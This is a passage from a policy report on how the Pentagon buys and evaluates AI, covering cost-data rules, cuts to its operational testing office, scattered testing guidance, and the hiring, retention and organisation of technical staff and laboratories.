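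Software that predicts when aircraft parts will fail is a harder case. Airlines buy similar products, but military aircraft fly differently, and a missed failure can kill a crew. A research center could test the software on the Air Force's own maintenance records, with at least one government engineer to define the test and question the result. The department has less commercial experience to draw on for targeting software, or for an agent that can change things on a military network, and a wrong answer would do more harm. The same office assistant can move into this group without anyone at the Army noticing, if the vendor's update lets it send orders or delete files.

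## Do testing and pricing rules protect a buyer without experts?

Besides hiring or borrowing experts, the government can make companies disclose information that an uninformed buyer would not know to ask for. Federal law and Pentagon policy require some sellers to certify their costs, document their products and submit them to independent tests. Program offices can also require a trial before they award a contract. These measures give officials more information, but the government still needs people who can understand it.

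### Certified cost data

Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962 after repeated revelations that contractors, mostly in defense, were overcharging the government. The act requires a company negotiating a large enough contract to hand over cost and pricing data, such as labor costs, invoices for similar sales and catalog prices, and to certify that the data are "accurate, complete, and current". If the company knowingly gave false or outdated figures, the government can reduce the price. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Toh and Gledhill (2025) consider this information especially valuable when a company has little or no competition.

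Suppose only one company can supply an Army planning tool, and its price includes $12 million for 80,000 hours of engineering at $150 an hour. If the company pays its engineers $120 an hour, an auditor can use its payroll records to show that the $150 figure is false, and the Army can recover $2.4 million. But if a competent team would need only 40,000 hours, the Army overpays by $6 million even though every certified fact may be true. Only someone who has built similar software is likely to notice that 80,000 hours is too many.

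AI licenses are harder to price. One more copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, and the company may spread its development costs over thousands of customers. Certified data could show what the company spent on training a model, but officials would still have to decide how much of that the Army should pay.

The act also leaves out most purchases. As Toh and Gledhill note, GAO found in 2022 that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts did not require certified data. Many of these contracts are small, but the parts supplier TransDigm arranged for 95 percent of its military contracts between January 2017 and June 2019 to fall below the act's threshold. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the high threshold and other loopholes let TransDigm earn $20.8 million in excess profits.

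Commercial products are exempt whatever they cost, because sales to the public are supposed to keep their prices competitive. Congress has widened the definition of "commercial" to include military products "of a type" that businesses or the public customarily use. Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the engine qualified as commercial. The Army's licenses for Palantir's Maven Smart System also count as commercial, although Toh and Gledhill doubt that Palantir could offer such a heavily customized product to the public.

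### Documents and trials

A company may know that it trained its detector mainly on desert images, and documentation rules can require it to tell the buyer. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, introduced "Data Cards" that describe datasets. It also requires government testers to use data independent of the contractor's training data.

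Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, praised the cards in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), but pointed out that no binding standard governs their structure or how the services label their data, and wanted common standards for them. Even a complete card is of little use to someone who does not know which omissions matter. Testers also need to know what data the company trained on to be sure that their own data are independent, but Toh and Gledhill write that technology contractors often disclose little about this.

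Trying a product before awarding the contract takes less technical knowledge, because soldiers can see whether it is useful. Maven's small first contracts worked this way. But someone still has to choose realistic conditions, run enough trials to support a conclusion and decide in advance what counts as a pass. Soldiers will quickly notice that a tool is slow or confusing, but they are much less likely to notice a rare fault.

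### The cuts at DOT&E

Independent operational testing can help a program manager who knows little about AI, because it brings in government experts from outside the program office. In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees such tests, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. This protection depends heavily on the office's staff.

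On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within seven days. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons and projected savings of more than $300 million a year.

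DOT&E then had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave a lower count of 82 civilians and 12 military staff, perhaps because it left out people on loan from the services. The 76 civilians above the new limit would have to cost almost $4 million each to account for the projected savings, so most of the savings must come from contracts and other spending.

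The office has partly recovered. By January 2026 it had 45 authorized civilian posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Air warfare had six posts, down from 14, and land warfare had five, down from 19, while the cyber program kept nine of its ten.

DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The reasons included finished tests, canceled or merged programs, and DOT&E's decisions that some programs no longer needed oversight. The number of programs per authorized civilian post still rose from about two to nearly four. The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had received more programs, programs in fields they did not know well, or both. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because the support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the FFRDC that manages the data, had stopped.

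The loss most relevant to AI was probably the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which DOT&E abolished. The directorate's acting head had co-sponsored *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) with DOT&E's chief scientist and its software and AI adviser. GAO's staffing figures are broken down by warfare area and do not show how many people still work on AI.

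The list also leaves out most programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding where AI buying is likely to grow. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programs, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E's staff feared that the services could use such routes to avoid operational testing. GAO described a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but reported no case of this happening. It also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

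DOT&E's acting director, Carroll Quade, promised in the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to keep using rigorous statistics and to combine evidence from all stages of a program, including the contractor's own tests. He wrote that testers need "deep and broad cutting-edge expertise" for complex systems. A smaller office will find it harder to provide that expertise, especially if it must decide which of the contractor's results to trust.

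By the end of July 2026, DOT&E's annual reports had disappeared from its public website. In an August letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) argued that the public needed them to judge whether expensive weapons were safe and effective. The Department called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to POGO, a watchdog group that reposted the documents. Pentagon buyers can presumably still get the reports internally, but outside engineers who might spot a weak test will have a harder time getting them.

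### What Congress enacted

Toh and Gledhill made their argument in October 2025, while Congress was still writing the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act. They expected military AI to become more expensive because companies would have to justify fewer of their prices. Both chambers' bills would have raised the threshold for requiring certified cost data from $2 million to $10 million. The Senate also wanted to count everything from "nontraditional" defense contractors as commercial, even products they had customized for the military.

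They expected a separate Senate proposal for an alternative testing pathway to make AI less safe. The proposal would have replaced fixed testing requirements with a more flexible process that relied substantially on companies' own tests. They also warned that it would blur the line between developmental and operational testing.

Toh and Gledhill's examples of companies overcharging the Pentagon involve spare parts and aircraft, not AI. Boeing charged the Air Force $4,000 for a soap dispenser, more than 80 times the commercial price. An official without an engineering degree could question that charge if someone looked up the commercial price. An advanced AI system may have no comparable product, so the same weakness in the rules could cost the Pentagon more, but Toh and Gledhill did not document an AI purchase where this happened.

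The final act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, kept the $10 million threshold. The new threshold may matter less for AI than the commercial exemption does, since the biggest AI agreements are far larger than $10 million.

Section 904 of the act also requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, including contracts with FFRDCs. In their August 2026 letter, Warren and her colleagues argued that the Department was not meeting this requirement. An instruction accompanying the 2026 spending law gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing. DOT&E had still not submitted the report in May.

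Other sections, which deal directly with AI, gave the Department 180 days to write a policy on AI cybersecurity and governance, covering threats such as tampered models and hidden instructions. They also required it to set up a team by June 2026 to develop common standards for testing AI models. These provisions could help a program office considerably if the team includes people who know how to test AI. They also add to the workload of the experts the Pentagon struggles to keep.

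Congress had not finalized the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and business groups were still lobbying committees in both chambers in October.

### The cost of the rules

Hegseth has defended faster buying as a deliberate trade-off. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Defense News. Delay can also be dangerous, because soldiers have to fight with older equipment while officials review new equipment.

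This argument is stronger for AI because the products change quickly. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Department to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney found that the services routinely took three to six months, or longer, to authorize software for their networks. If a vendor releases a model every two months, officials who take six months will approve one that is three releases old. But 30 days leaves little time to test whether the new model has lost an ability the old one had.

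Supporters of a higher cost-data threshold say companies cannot easily put a figure on intangible investments such as training and software development. A company that sells mostly to businesses may also decide a small military contract is not worth the paperwork. Rules like these were among the obstacles Bowne described. Buyers never see the offers such companies decide not to make, so a rule's drawbacks can be as hard to measure as its benefits.

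Toh and Gledhill reply that companies already track these costs routinely and can charge the government for complying. They also blame some of the delays on contractors that withhold data. GAO's 2022 finding weakens both sides' arguments, because if most contracts never require certified data, the requirement cannot cause most delays or prevent most overcharging.

Before the 2025 cuts, the Department had already asked the Defense Science Board (2024) for ways to make testing more efficient and its oversight more effective. In December 2025 GAO found that policies for most weapons spending did not reflect leading practices such as involving testers early. Faults found early are cheaper to fix, so earlier testing could save time and money. Toh and Gledhill worried mainly that a company's results would replace an independent test, and earlier testing does not require that. But testers who combine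 company and government data need to know how the company produced its results, and that probably takes more expertise than running a standard test at the end.

### Guidance for program offices

Good guidance could also help program offices that lack experts. In 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no concrete plan or timeline for writing it. The military services had no guidance of their own, though their officials said it would help. GAO asked 13 private companies how they bought AI and recommended that the Pentagon and the services draw on the companies' methods.

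By May 2025 the CDAO had published a general strategy for adopting AI and drafted a decision aid, and GAO rated its recommendation to the Department as partly addressed. The Army, Navy and Air Force were mostly waiting for the central guidance before writing their own.

Program offices now have far more written guidance, but it is scattered. Besides the 2024 manual on operational testing, they have the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). An Air Force guidebook, written with MIT in 2022, covers the steps from defining the problem to choosing a contract and listing what the company must deliver. Courtney considered it the most structured process available to program managers in any service, but it is informal and offices follow it inconsistently.

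The services also disagree about what counts as enough evidence. If the Air Force certifies software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers do not even have to review the Air Force's results. A common standard would let an office with few experts rely on another service's work, though the office would still need to check how ship turbines differ from aircraft engines.

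More detailed instructions may not be possible yet for some systems. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental testing office, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget published memorandum M-25-22, on buying AI efficiently. It tells federal agencies to protect their rights to data and intellectual property, avoid dependence on a single vendor, and monitor performance after awarding a contract. The memorandum applies to much of the Pentagon's ordinary business software, but not to AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes weapons, intelligence systems, and command and control. It therefore does not bind the military in the purchases where mistakes could do the most harm.

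### The Software Acquisition Pathway on paper

In June 2026, Lugo and Davis examined whether this guidance would be enough for a program office buying AI. They focused on the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying custom software. In the planning phase, a program office writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. It then develops and delivers the software in short cycles.

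Lugo and Davis followed two hypothetical programs through the planning phase. One used AI to combine images, radar and intercepted signals and recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that planned fuel-efficient flights. They compared the tasks in each program with about 20 documents, including Pentagon instructions, service regulations and AI guidance. They rated the guidance on five areas of concern as explicit, partial or absent.

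| Area | Rating for the targeting program | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standards for the origin, labeling and versions of training data |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking data, models and software in each release |
| Support over the system's life | Partial | Unclear triggers for retraining |
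| Human oversight | Partial | Principles without standard reviews or decision criteria |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner but had gaps for the targeting software, which suggests that the problem comes from AI and not just from vague software policy. If the targeting software failed, for example, the office might be unable to tell whether someone had attacked the code, corrupted the training data or compromised a model from another supplier.

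Even the explicit rating for testing depends on the office finding the right supplementary documents. An experienced AI tester would know to look for them, but a generalist might follow the core instructions and write a test suited to conventional software. Lugo and Davis recommended a special AI route within the pathway and clearer requirements for the documents that offices already have to write.

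The study tested the guidance but did not measure its results. Both programs were hypothetical, and one person who had worked in defense acquisition made all the ratings. The rating for support may also be too generous because it relied partly on M-25-22, which would probably not apply to a real targeting system.

### Other transaction agreements

Other transaction agreements remove several of these protections. They are exempt from the usual competition rules and the requirement for certified cost data, and a prototype can lead to a production contract without another full competition. In return, the Pentagon can sign faster and may attract companies that would refuse a standard contract. Its awards through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Gledhill cite.

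An official can still negotiate for cost figures, training records or a hidden test, but must think to ask for them. A standard contract may protect an official who has never heard of the problem, because it includes clauses that other people wrote years ago. An other transaction agreement has fewer such clauses, which lets a knowledgeable buyer get terms that suit the product, but an inexperienced buyer may accept whatever the company proposes.

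The prototype phase can make up for some of this lost information if the buyer treats it as a real trial. The Army's augmented reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, shows how this can fail. The Army began working with Microsoft in 2018 under an arrangement potentially worth about $22 billion. In 2022, the inspector general found that officials had not defined a minimum level of user acceptance for judging whether the headset met soldiers' needs. A congressman said at a hearing on the 2023 defense bill that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment from wearing it. By October 2025, the Army had spent $1.5 billion without choosing an effective prototype, and Anduril was due to take over the contract.

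Certified cost data would not have fixed the headset's discomfort, and a buyer doesn't need a machine learning expert to set a minimum score for user acceptance. But the prototype phase did limit the damage, since the Army didn't buy the full $22 billion worth of headsets. A Senate proposal for the fiscal 2026 act would have let the Pentagon skip that phase for some "emergent and proven technologies" and go straight to production.

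## Can the Pentagon hire and keep the technical staff it needs?

The Pentagon needs some engineers and scientists of its own, even with outside advisers and stricter rules. It has lost such people to industry for decades. In 2000 it lost most of a research group unmatched elsewhere in the Department.

### The fiber-optics researchers

In 1977 the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington built the first fiber-optic acoustic sensor, which used light in a glass fiber to detect sound. Later versions could also detect vibration, temperature and magnetic fields. A buried fiber can detect people or vehicles passing above it. By the late 1990s the laboratory had the Defense Department's only world-class expertise in fiber-optic sensing.

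Companies were investing heavily in optical fiber, which also carries telephone and internet traffic. They began recruiting the laboratory's researchers in 1999, and in 2000 they hired away 20 of the 26. Within 18 months the group had collapsed. The companies offered raises of 50 to 100 percent and stock options, and opened new offices for researchers who didn't want to move. Five of those who left were fellows of the Optical Society of America.

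Money was the biggest reason for the departures, but the laboratory had always paid less than industry. It had kept good people by offering important work, some freedom, modern equipment and strong colleagues. By 2000 several of these attractions had weakened. The laboratory waited years for new buildings. The Navy had moved its personnel office to a regional center 140 miles away, which mostly served organizations that did no research. Each departure also gave the remaining staff less reason to stay, because they had lost a good colleague.

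The laboratory lost 20 of its roughly 1,575 scientists and engineers in a year. They came from four small teams, and the Department had nobody else to take over their work. It lost its expertise in an entire subject, but in a count of all technical staff this could have looked like normal turnover. The same could happen with AI, where a laboratory may have only a few people who know how to test a model.

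The fullest account comes from a laboratory employee who was arguing for higher pay, and it does not describe any purchase that went wrong as a result. The companies were also hiring at the peak of a telecommunications boom that soon ended. Still, Emil Michael also gave high industry pay as one reason the CDAO lost talent.

### Federal and industry pay

The pay gap depends heavily on the grade at which the government hires someone. Most federal professionals are on the General Schedule, a pay scale that runs from GS-1 to GS-15. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares a government offer and a private one to a hypothetical data scientist with a bachelor's degree and two years of experience building models. The government offer, a GS-7 post, pays about 38 percent of the private salary.

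Two recent recruiting programs, Tech Force and War Force, hire at much higher grades (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025; Terrill, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*, 2026).

| Position | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Entry-level data scientist, GS-7 | $55,000 |
| War Force engineer, GS-14 | From $125,776 |
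| Tech Force recruit, GS-13 or GS-14 | About $130,000 to $195,000 |
| Imaginary offer from a mid-tier technology company | $145,000, plus equity and a signing bonus |

The lowest War Force salary is about 87 percent of the imaginary company's offer, so the government can come fairly close to matching private pay for an early-career engineer. But under the standard rules, someone without a master's degree typically cannot start above GS-7, no matter how good their work is. For these applicants, the qualification rules are a bigger obstacle than the pay scale.

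The federal pay scale is the obstacle to hiring senior experts. ARI cites a RAND study in which a private recruiter said their company paid software engineers more than the law allows any GS-15 employee or senior federal executive to earn. The $145,000 offer is an illustration, not a survey result, and leading AI companies may pay several times as much. The Pentagon is unlikely to outbid them for the people who design the largest models. But an evaluation team needs someone who has recently trained and tested models, and many people with that experience earn less than those designers.

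### Delays, careers and working conditions

In a hypothetical example from ARI, a data scientist hears nothing from the government for more than five weeks and takes a private-sector job. Real applicants can also wait a long time after they are selected. In May 2026, Tech Force had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work, according to FedScoop (2026).

Security clearances add to the delay. The Pentagon's June 2026 review of its research enterprise found a clearance backlog and recommended using AI to speed up processing, Air Force Times reported. An engineer waiting for a clearance cannot look at the classified images that a detector must process.

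Military careers can also discourage people from developing technical skills. ARI cites earlier researchers who heard that sailors who spent time on AI instead of traditional assignments became "unpromotable". In ARI's second imaginary case, a sailor wins an award for software that predicts equipment failures, and the Navy then sends him back to his standard career path. To take a civilian AI job at a laboratory, he would have to leave the Navy, earn a degree and apply again, which could take more than a year. The Army and Navy have since created specialist AI and robotics careers. But the services are developing their career tracks separately and have no system for lending specialists to one another.

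The work and the facilities may also give scientists reasons to leave. Those who mostly supervise contracts lose the hands-on research that attracted many of them, and their buildings are often decades old. Laboratories can use a faster approval process only for construction projects of up to $9 million, a limit that has changed little in 20 years, according to DefenseScoop. The June review recommended raising it to $20 million.

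Government scientists traditionally accepted lower pay partly because their jobs were secure, but that security looked doubtful in 2025. During the federal shutdown that October, about 80 percent of the civilian staff at the Air Force Research Laboratory and AFWERX, the service's innovation arm, had to stay home (Montalbano, 2025, *AFRL operating with skeleton crew during government shutdown*).

### Special powers for the laboratories

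Congress has repeatedly let defense laboratories bypass standard personnel rules. Those with the most freedom, the Science and Technology Reinvention Laboratories (STRLs), can use broad pay bands instead of General Schedule grades and hire some specialists directly, without the usual competition among applicants.

The Pentagon has often been slow to let its laboratories use special personnel powers. The defense act for fiscal 2001 moved control of the laboratories' experimental personnel systems from the government's central personnel agency to the Department. Two years later the Department had not used this authority. It had also blocked two earlier provisions that allowed it to waive burdensome rules, and seven senators wrote to the Defense Secretary to complain. One proposal at the time would have let the three main service laboratories make immediate job offers, saving up to five weeks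 per hire.

Congress later granted direct-hire powers of this kind, but they gave little protection in 2025, when the laboratories could not make full use of them. These powers shorten the search for a candidate, but a director still needs permission to fill the post. Under the hiring freeze, directors probably could not get that permission in many cases. Faster hiring also could not stop experienced people from accepting the resignation offer.

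The losses of 2025 are therefore weak evidence against the special personnel systems, and better evidence that a hiring power does little good if the Department's leaders can suspend hiring. Of all the remedies, these systems come closest to solving the problem in the fiber-optics case, because a director could use them to make a quick counteroffer or replace a specialist before the rest of the team left.

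### Insourcing in 2009 and 2025

When Robert Gates announced 20,000 more acquisition staff in 2009, he also wanted to cut the number of support contractors to its pre-2001 level and give their work to full-time government employees. According to Federal News Network's *Will Hegseth's insourcing push really cut waste?*, converting the jobs cost more than expected. Slow hiring and competition from private employers made technical posts hard to fill, and the services grew frustrated. The Department soon acknowledged that it was not saving money.

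Stan Soloway, a former Pentagon official who later represented contractors, called the results "only modest at best" and said it did not really matter who did most of the work that moved in-house. Engineering missed its growth target, which partly supports his view. Andrew Hunter, a former Air Force acquisition chief, told Federal News Network that the federal personnel system could not attract and keep experts in large numbers.

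Saving money was probably the wrong test for the technical jobs, because a government engineer who costs as much as a contractor may still be worth hiring if the engineer stops one bad purchase. But counting the contractor posts converted to government jobs encourages offices to start with the jobs that are easiest to fill, and AI jobs are among the hardest.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered offices to justify new IT consulting or management contracts worth more than $10 million. Before signing one, an office had to submit a cost-benefit analysis and explain why its own staff could not do the work. In another order that month, he required many contracts worth more than $1 million to go to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, for review. If the group did not object within two business days, the purchase could proceed.

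Hunter doubted that anyone could analyze a contract properly in two days. As acquisition chief, he had generally reviewed contracts only when they approached $1 billion, and he expected the $10 million threshold to overwhelm the officials responsible.

In Defense One's *SecDef wants to insource work*, a former Defense Business Board member made the more basic objection that the orders included no plan for recruiting the people they assumed the Department had. The administration was also eliminating programs, such as the Digital Service, that had brought technologists into government.

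The staff cuts also worked against the orders. The Department lost about 7,600 IT employees, according to Terrill. Some of them could have taken over the consultants' work. The orders may have ended some wasteful contracts, but favoring in-house staff cannot add expertise unless the Department also hires.

### Tech Force and War Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, launched Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two-year terms. The program assesses applicants centrally and offers them to agencies, so agencies do not have to run their own searches. Its first target was 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026.

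By mid-November about 500 Tech Force engineers had started work across the government (Alder 2026, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*). That was half the target, more than seven months after the deadline. Even so, Tech Force has recruited more people than earlier programs of its kind. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in roughly a year, and the U.S. Digital Corps took on 70 fellows in 2024, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Hiring has also sped up since June, when only about 60 recruits had started.

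The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, blamed the delays on the long process of getting new employees started. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's program for approving cloud services, said that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. His post on the subject led to his temporary suspension. OPM told Alder that it would reach its goal.

War Force, the Pentagon's branch of Tech Force, dates from June 2026. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* gave a goal of attracting "hundreds" of qualified applicants but no target for hires. OPM's November figure of 500 engineers did not show how many had joined through War Force. Applications closed in July and interviews were due to continue into August, so the first recruits have had little time to produce results.

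The Pentagon calls these recruits forward-deployed engineers, a term software companies use for engineers who work alongside a customer. They will install AI models and other new technology, connect it to existing systems, and build and maintain software. Some will work with individual military units. On its recruiting page, *Build with us*, the CDAO asks for "builders who care about shipped capability, not policy decks." *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the recruitment announcement also promised access to "policymaking". But OPM did not list comparing companies' proposals among the recruits' duties.

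War Force adds software developers, so it can improve purchases only indirectly. An engineer who connects a vendor's model to an Army database will soon find out whether the product works as promised. The engineer might also write a small tool that the unit would otherwise have bought. But what the engineer learns about the vendor's product will not affect the next contract unless somebody on the evaluation team asks.

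### Training the people already there

The Pentagon could train evaluators and contracting officers without waiting for new recruits, but its latest training requirement covers cybersecurity staff. In November 2026 it said that AI would become a mandatory part of their training (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). Mark Gorak, the official in charge, said he was short 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000.

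Gorak also wants to hire people by giving them realistic tasks on a simulated network, whatever their degrees or years of experience. The same method would suit AI evaluators. An office could give applicants a vendor's test report that contains data leakage and see who notices it. Hiring this way would also help self-taught people like the imaginary sailor.

Existing buyers have little time for courses. Novak, Bouffard and Miles (2025), in *Accelerating the Future*, repeat a common view that contracting officers are too busy with daily tasks to try new approaches. They put the acquisition workforce at 157,594 people in late 2022. Giving each of them three days of AI training would take about 470,000 working days, or roughly a year's work for 2,000 people. Training only the staff who are about to buy AI, just before they write the solicitation, would be much cheaper. They would still need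 a specialist for the harder technical questions.

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory panel created by Congress, proposed a digital service academy as a longer-term solution. Graduates of this new university would work for the government as civilians, much as West Point graduates serve in the Army. The commission considered the Department's lack of AI talent one of the greatest obstacles to getting the country ready for AI by 2025, as GAO noted.

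Congress chose a more modest version in the defense act for fiscal 2023, which authorized a Cyber and Digital Service Academy. Despite its name, this is a scholarship program that pays for students to attend existing universities in return for government service. It is cheaper and quicker to start than building a university, but neither version would supply experienced evaluators soon, because new graduates need several years of practice.

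### The AI workforce the Department could not count

These programs would be easier to plan if the Department knew which AI specialists it already had. In December 2023 GAO found that the Department could not fully identify them or the jobs that needed them. It had described the main kinds of AI work and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist. But it had not put anyone in charge of the remaining steps, which included marking the jobs in its personnel databases and setting qualifications.

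GAO recommended that the Department set a timeline, assign that responsibility, and make its workforce plans consistent. The Department partly agreed and expected to decide by March 2027 who would be responsible. In September 2025, GAO considered the recommendation on workforce plans partly addressed and the other two open, and said the Department had provided no new information since August 2024.

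In the meantime, managers have often relied on personal contacts and word of mouth to find AI specialists, according to *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report also describes an experiment that used machine learning to search personnel files for likely skills. CSET's follow-up study, *DOD's Emerging Digital Workforce* (2023), drew on 25 interviews and found that the military services still lacked common criteria for identifying such people. An Army program office could therefore pay a consultant to test a model while a qualified Air Force officer works on something unrelated.

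The Department also lacks comprehensive data on which AI specialists leave and why, according to ARI. Without such data, it cannot easily tell whether a raise would have kept them or whether they left because of dull work or old laboratories.

### Two-year recruits and career staff

Short-term recruits can bring skills that a career engineer may not have had time to learn. Someone who spent last year building AI agents at a software company will know how current agents fail, which matters because commercial models change every few months. People may also be more willing to join the government for two years than for a whole career.

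Two years is short compared with a military purchase, though. Suppose an engineer joins in January 2027 and helps write the requirement for a planning assistant. The Army chooses a vendor in 2028 and receives a major update in 2030. By then the engineer has left, and the remaining officials may not know why the Army insisted on a particular test or what the vendor promised to fix. A career engineer could remember both, and would also have seen how the vendor behaved on earlier contracts.

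Career staff are also likely to be more independent. Tech Force borrows managers who take unpaid leave from private companies to join the government, according to FedScoop. Partner companies also nominate employees for temporary service and help recruits find private jobs afterwards, according to OPM's announcement of new partners. One partner is Scale AI, a Pentagon supplier.

An official can stay out of decisions about a current employer, as with the Army's Detachment 201. A recruit's hopes of a future job are harder to guard against. An engineer with six months left may be reluctant to criticize a company that could soon be hiring. Career employees can have the same hopes, as the fiber-optics researchers' departure for industry suggests, but their jobs do not all end on a fixed date.

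Source selection needs both groups, but it depends more on career staff, who will have to work with the winning company for years. Training and the laboratories' hiring powers are more likely than War Force in its present form to improve these decisions, because they strengthen the staff who judge proposals or advise the judges. Tech Force recruits can stay in government after their two years, and how many do may eventually matter more to buyers than how many joined. The Pentagon could also assign a few War Force engineers to the teams that compare AI proposals, as long as they have no ties to the bidders.

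## How could laboratories and buying offices be reorganised to restore technical judgement?

Even if the Department hires more engineers, it still has to decide where they should work and who has to listen to them. Some reformers want to give the defense laboratories better buildings and more autonomy. The Pentagon's June 2026 review proposed changing the laboratories' budgets and the rules that apply to them, and other critics would let outside organizations run them. The Department could also put its few AI evaluators in one unit that serves many program offices.

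### Stronger laboratories

Don DeYoung, who called government scientists the "yardstick" for checking companies' claims, made five proposals in 2009:

- Split the government's senior civil servants into managers and technical specialists, both equal in rank to generals and admirals, and let the specialists run the laboratories.
- Keep the laboratories' special personnel systems out of the Pentagon-wide pay system of the time, and let them try new ones. (Congress voted to abolish the wider system later that year.)
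- Create a separate construction budget for research, so that a new laboratory does not have to compete with hospitals and housing.
- Give civilian directors back the powers over programs, staff, money and buildings that they had lost during the previous two decades.
- Share authority between a military officer, who keeps the laboratory close to its service, and a senior civilian, who provides long-term direction and technical oversight.

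The Navy's experience explains why DeYoung included control over buildings. In 2003 the Navy put the facilities of eight commands under one organization, which planned a standard level of service for every base. A standard that suits piers and housing is far too low for a nanoscience laboratory. The Naval Research Laboratory kept control of its own buildings. Its scientists wrote an algorithm that let old and new military phones work together. DeYoung said the algorithm had saved nearly $600 million, nine times what the Navy expected to save by consolidating its bases. That comparison may overstate the value of controlling the buildings, though, because the scientists might have written the same algorithm in a building that somebody else managed.

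New powers may not help laboratory directors who need permission to use the ones they have. Williams and Fischer give the example of small construction projects, which the law lets directors pay for from discretionary budgets. The services' leaders must approve the spending and often refuse. Senior officials outside the laboratories must also approve the use of special hiring powers. Fischer was well placed to see such refusals as head of the Pentagon's laboratories office from 2009 to 2015. He and Williams recommended that the Air Force let the head of its research laboratory use every power in the law without further approval, then hold that person responsible for the results. Air Force leaders could order this themselves, so it is probably the quickest way to strengthen a laboratory.

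None of DeYoung's five proposals would require a program office to consult a laboratory, even though in his leading example, the Seawolf's torpedo doors, the Navy had the right experts and nobody asked them. The Defense Science Board came closer to solving that problem in 2017. *Defense Research Enterprise Assessment Urges Deeper Integration, Greater Managerial Autonomy* (Thomas, 2017) reports that the board wanted the laboratories to have more independence and a stronger role in acquisitions and in writing technology requirements.

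The Ronald Reagan Institute, a policy organization, recommended an audit to make sure that government scientists are not developing technology that the Pentagon could buy off the shelf or from a start-up. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to the recommendation, told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) that the service laboratories often exist for unusual missions, such as 20-year projects that private investors would not fund.

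That test is sensible for a laboratory's products but works less well for its staff. A scientist who builds an image detector that industry already sells may learn how to judge the next one, and an audit that counted only useful inventions would treat this experience as waste. The laboratories would still have to show that the scientists who gain the experience advise buyers.

### The June 2026 review

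The Pentagon's reviewers wanted to "fix the system around its institutions" rather than close or merge laboratories, according to Defense News' *The Pentagon's research infrastructure is deteriorating, study finds* (2026). Their 14 recommendations covered infrastructure, workforce and efficiency.

Their top recommendation resembles DeYoung's construction budget. Congress now provides military construction money in 13 categories, and in several of them laboratory projects compete with repairs to moldy barracks and better child care. The reviewers asked for a separate fund that the services could not spend on anything else. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years* (2026), the fund would start at $650 million, about 3 percent of all military construction money in fiscal 2026, and reach almost $952 million in its fifth year. The article gives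 a total of just under $5 billion, but five annual payments rising between those amounts cannot add up to more than about $4.5 billion.

The money would matter for AI because some laboratories on military bases lack enough stable electricity to run it or enough bandwidth to share large datasets. Scientists there may be unable to repeat the tests that a vendor reports.

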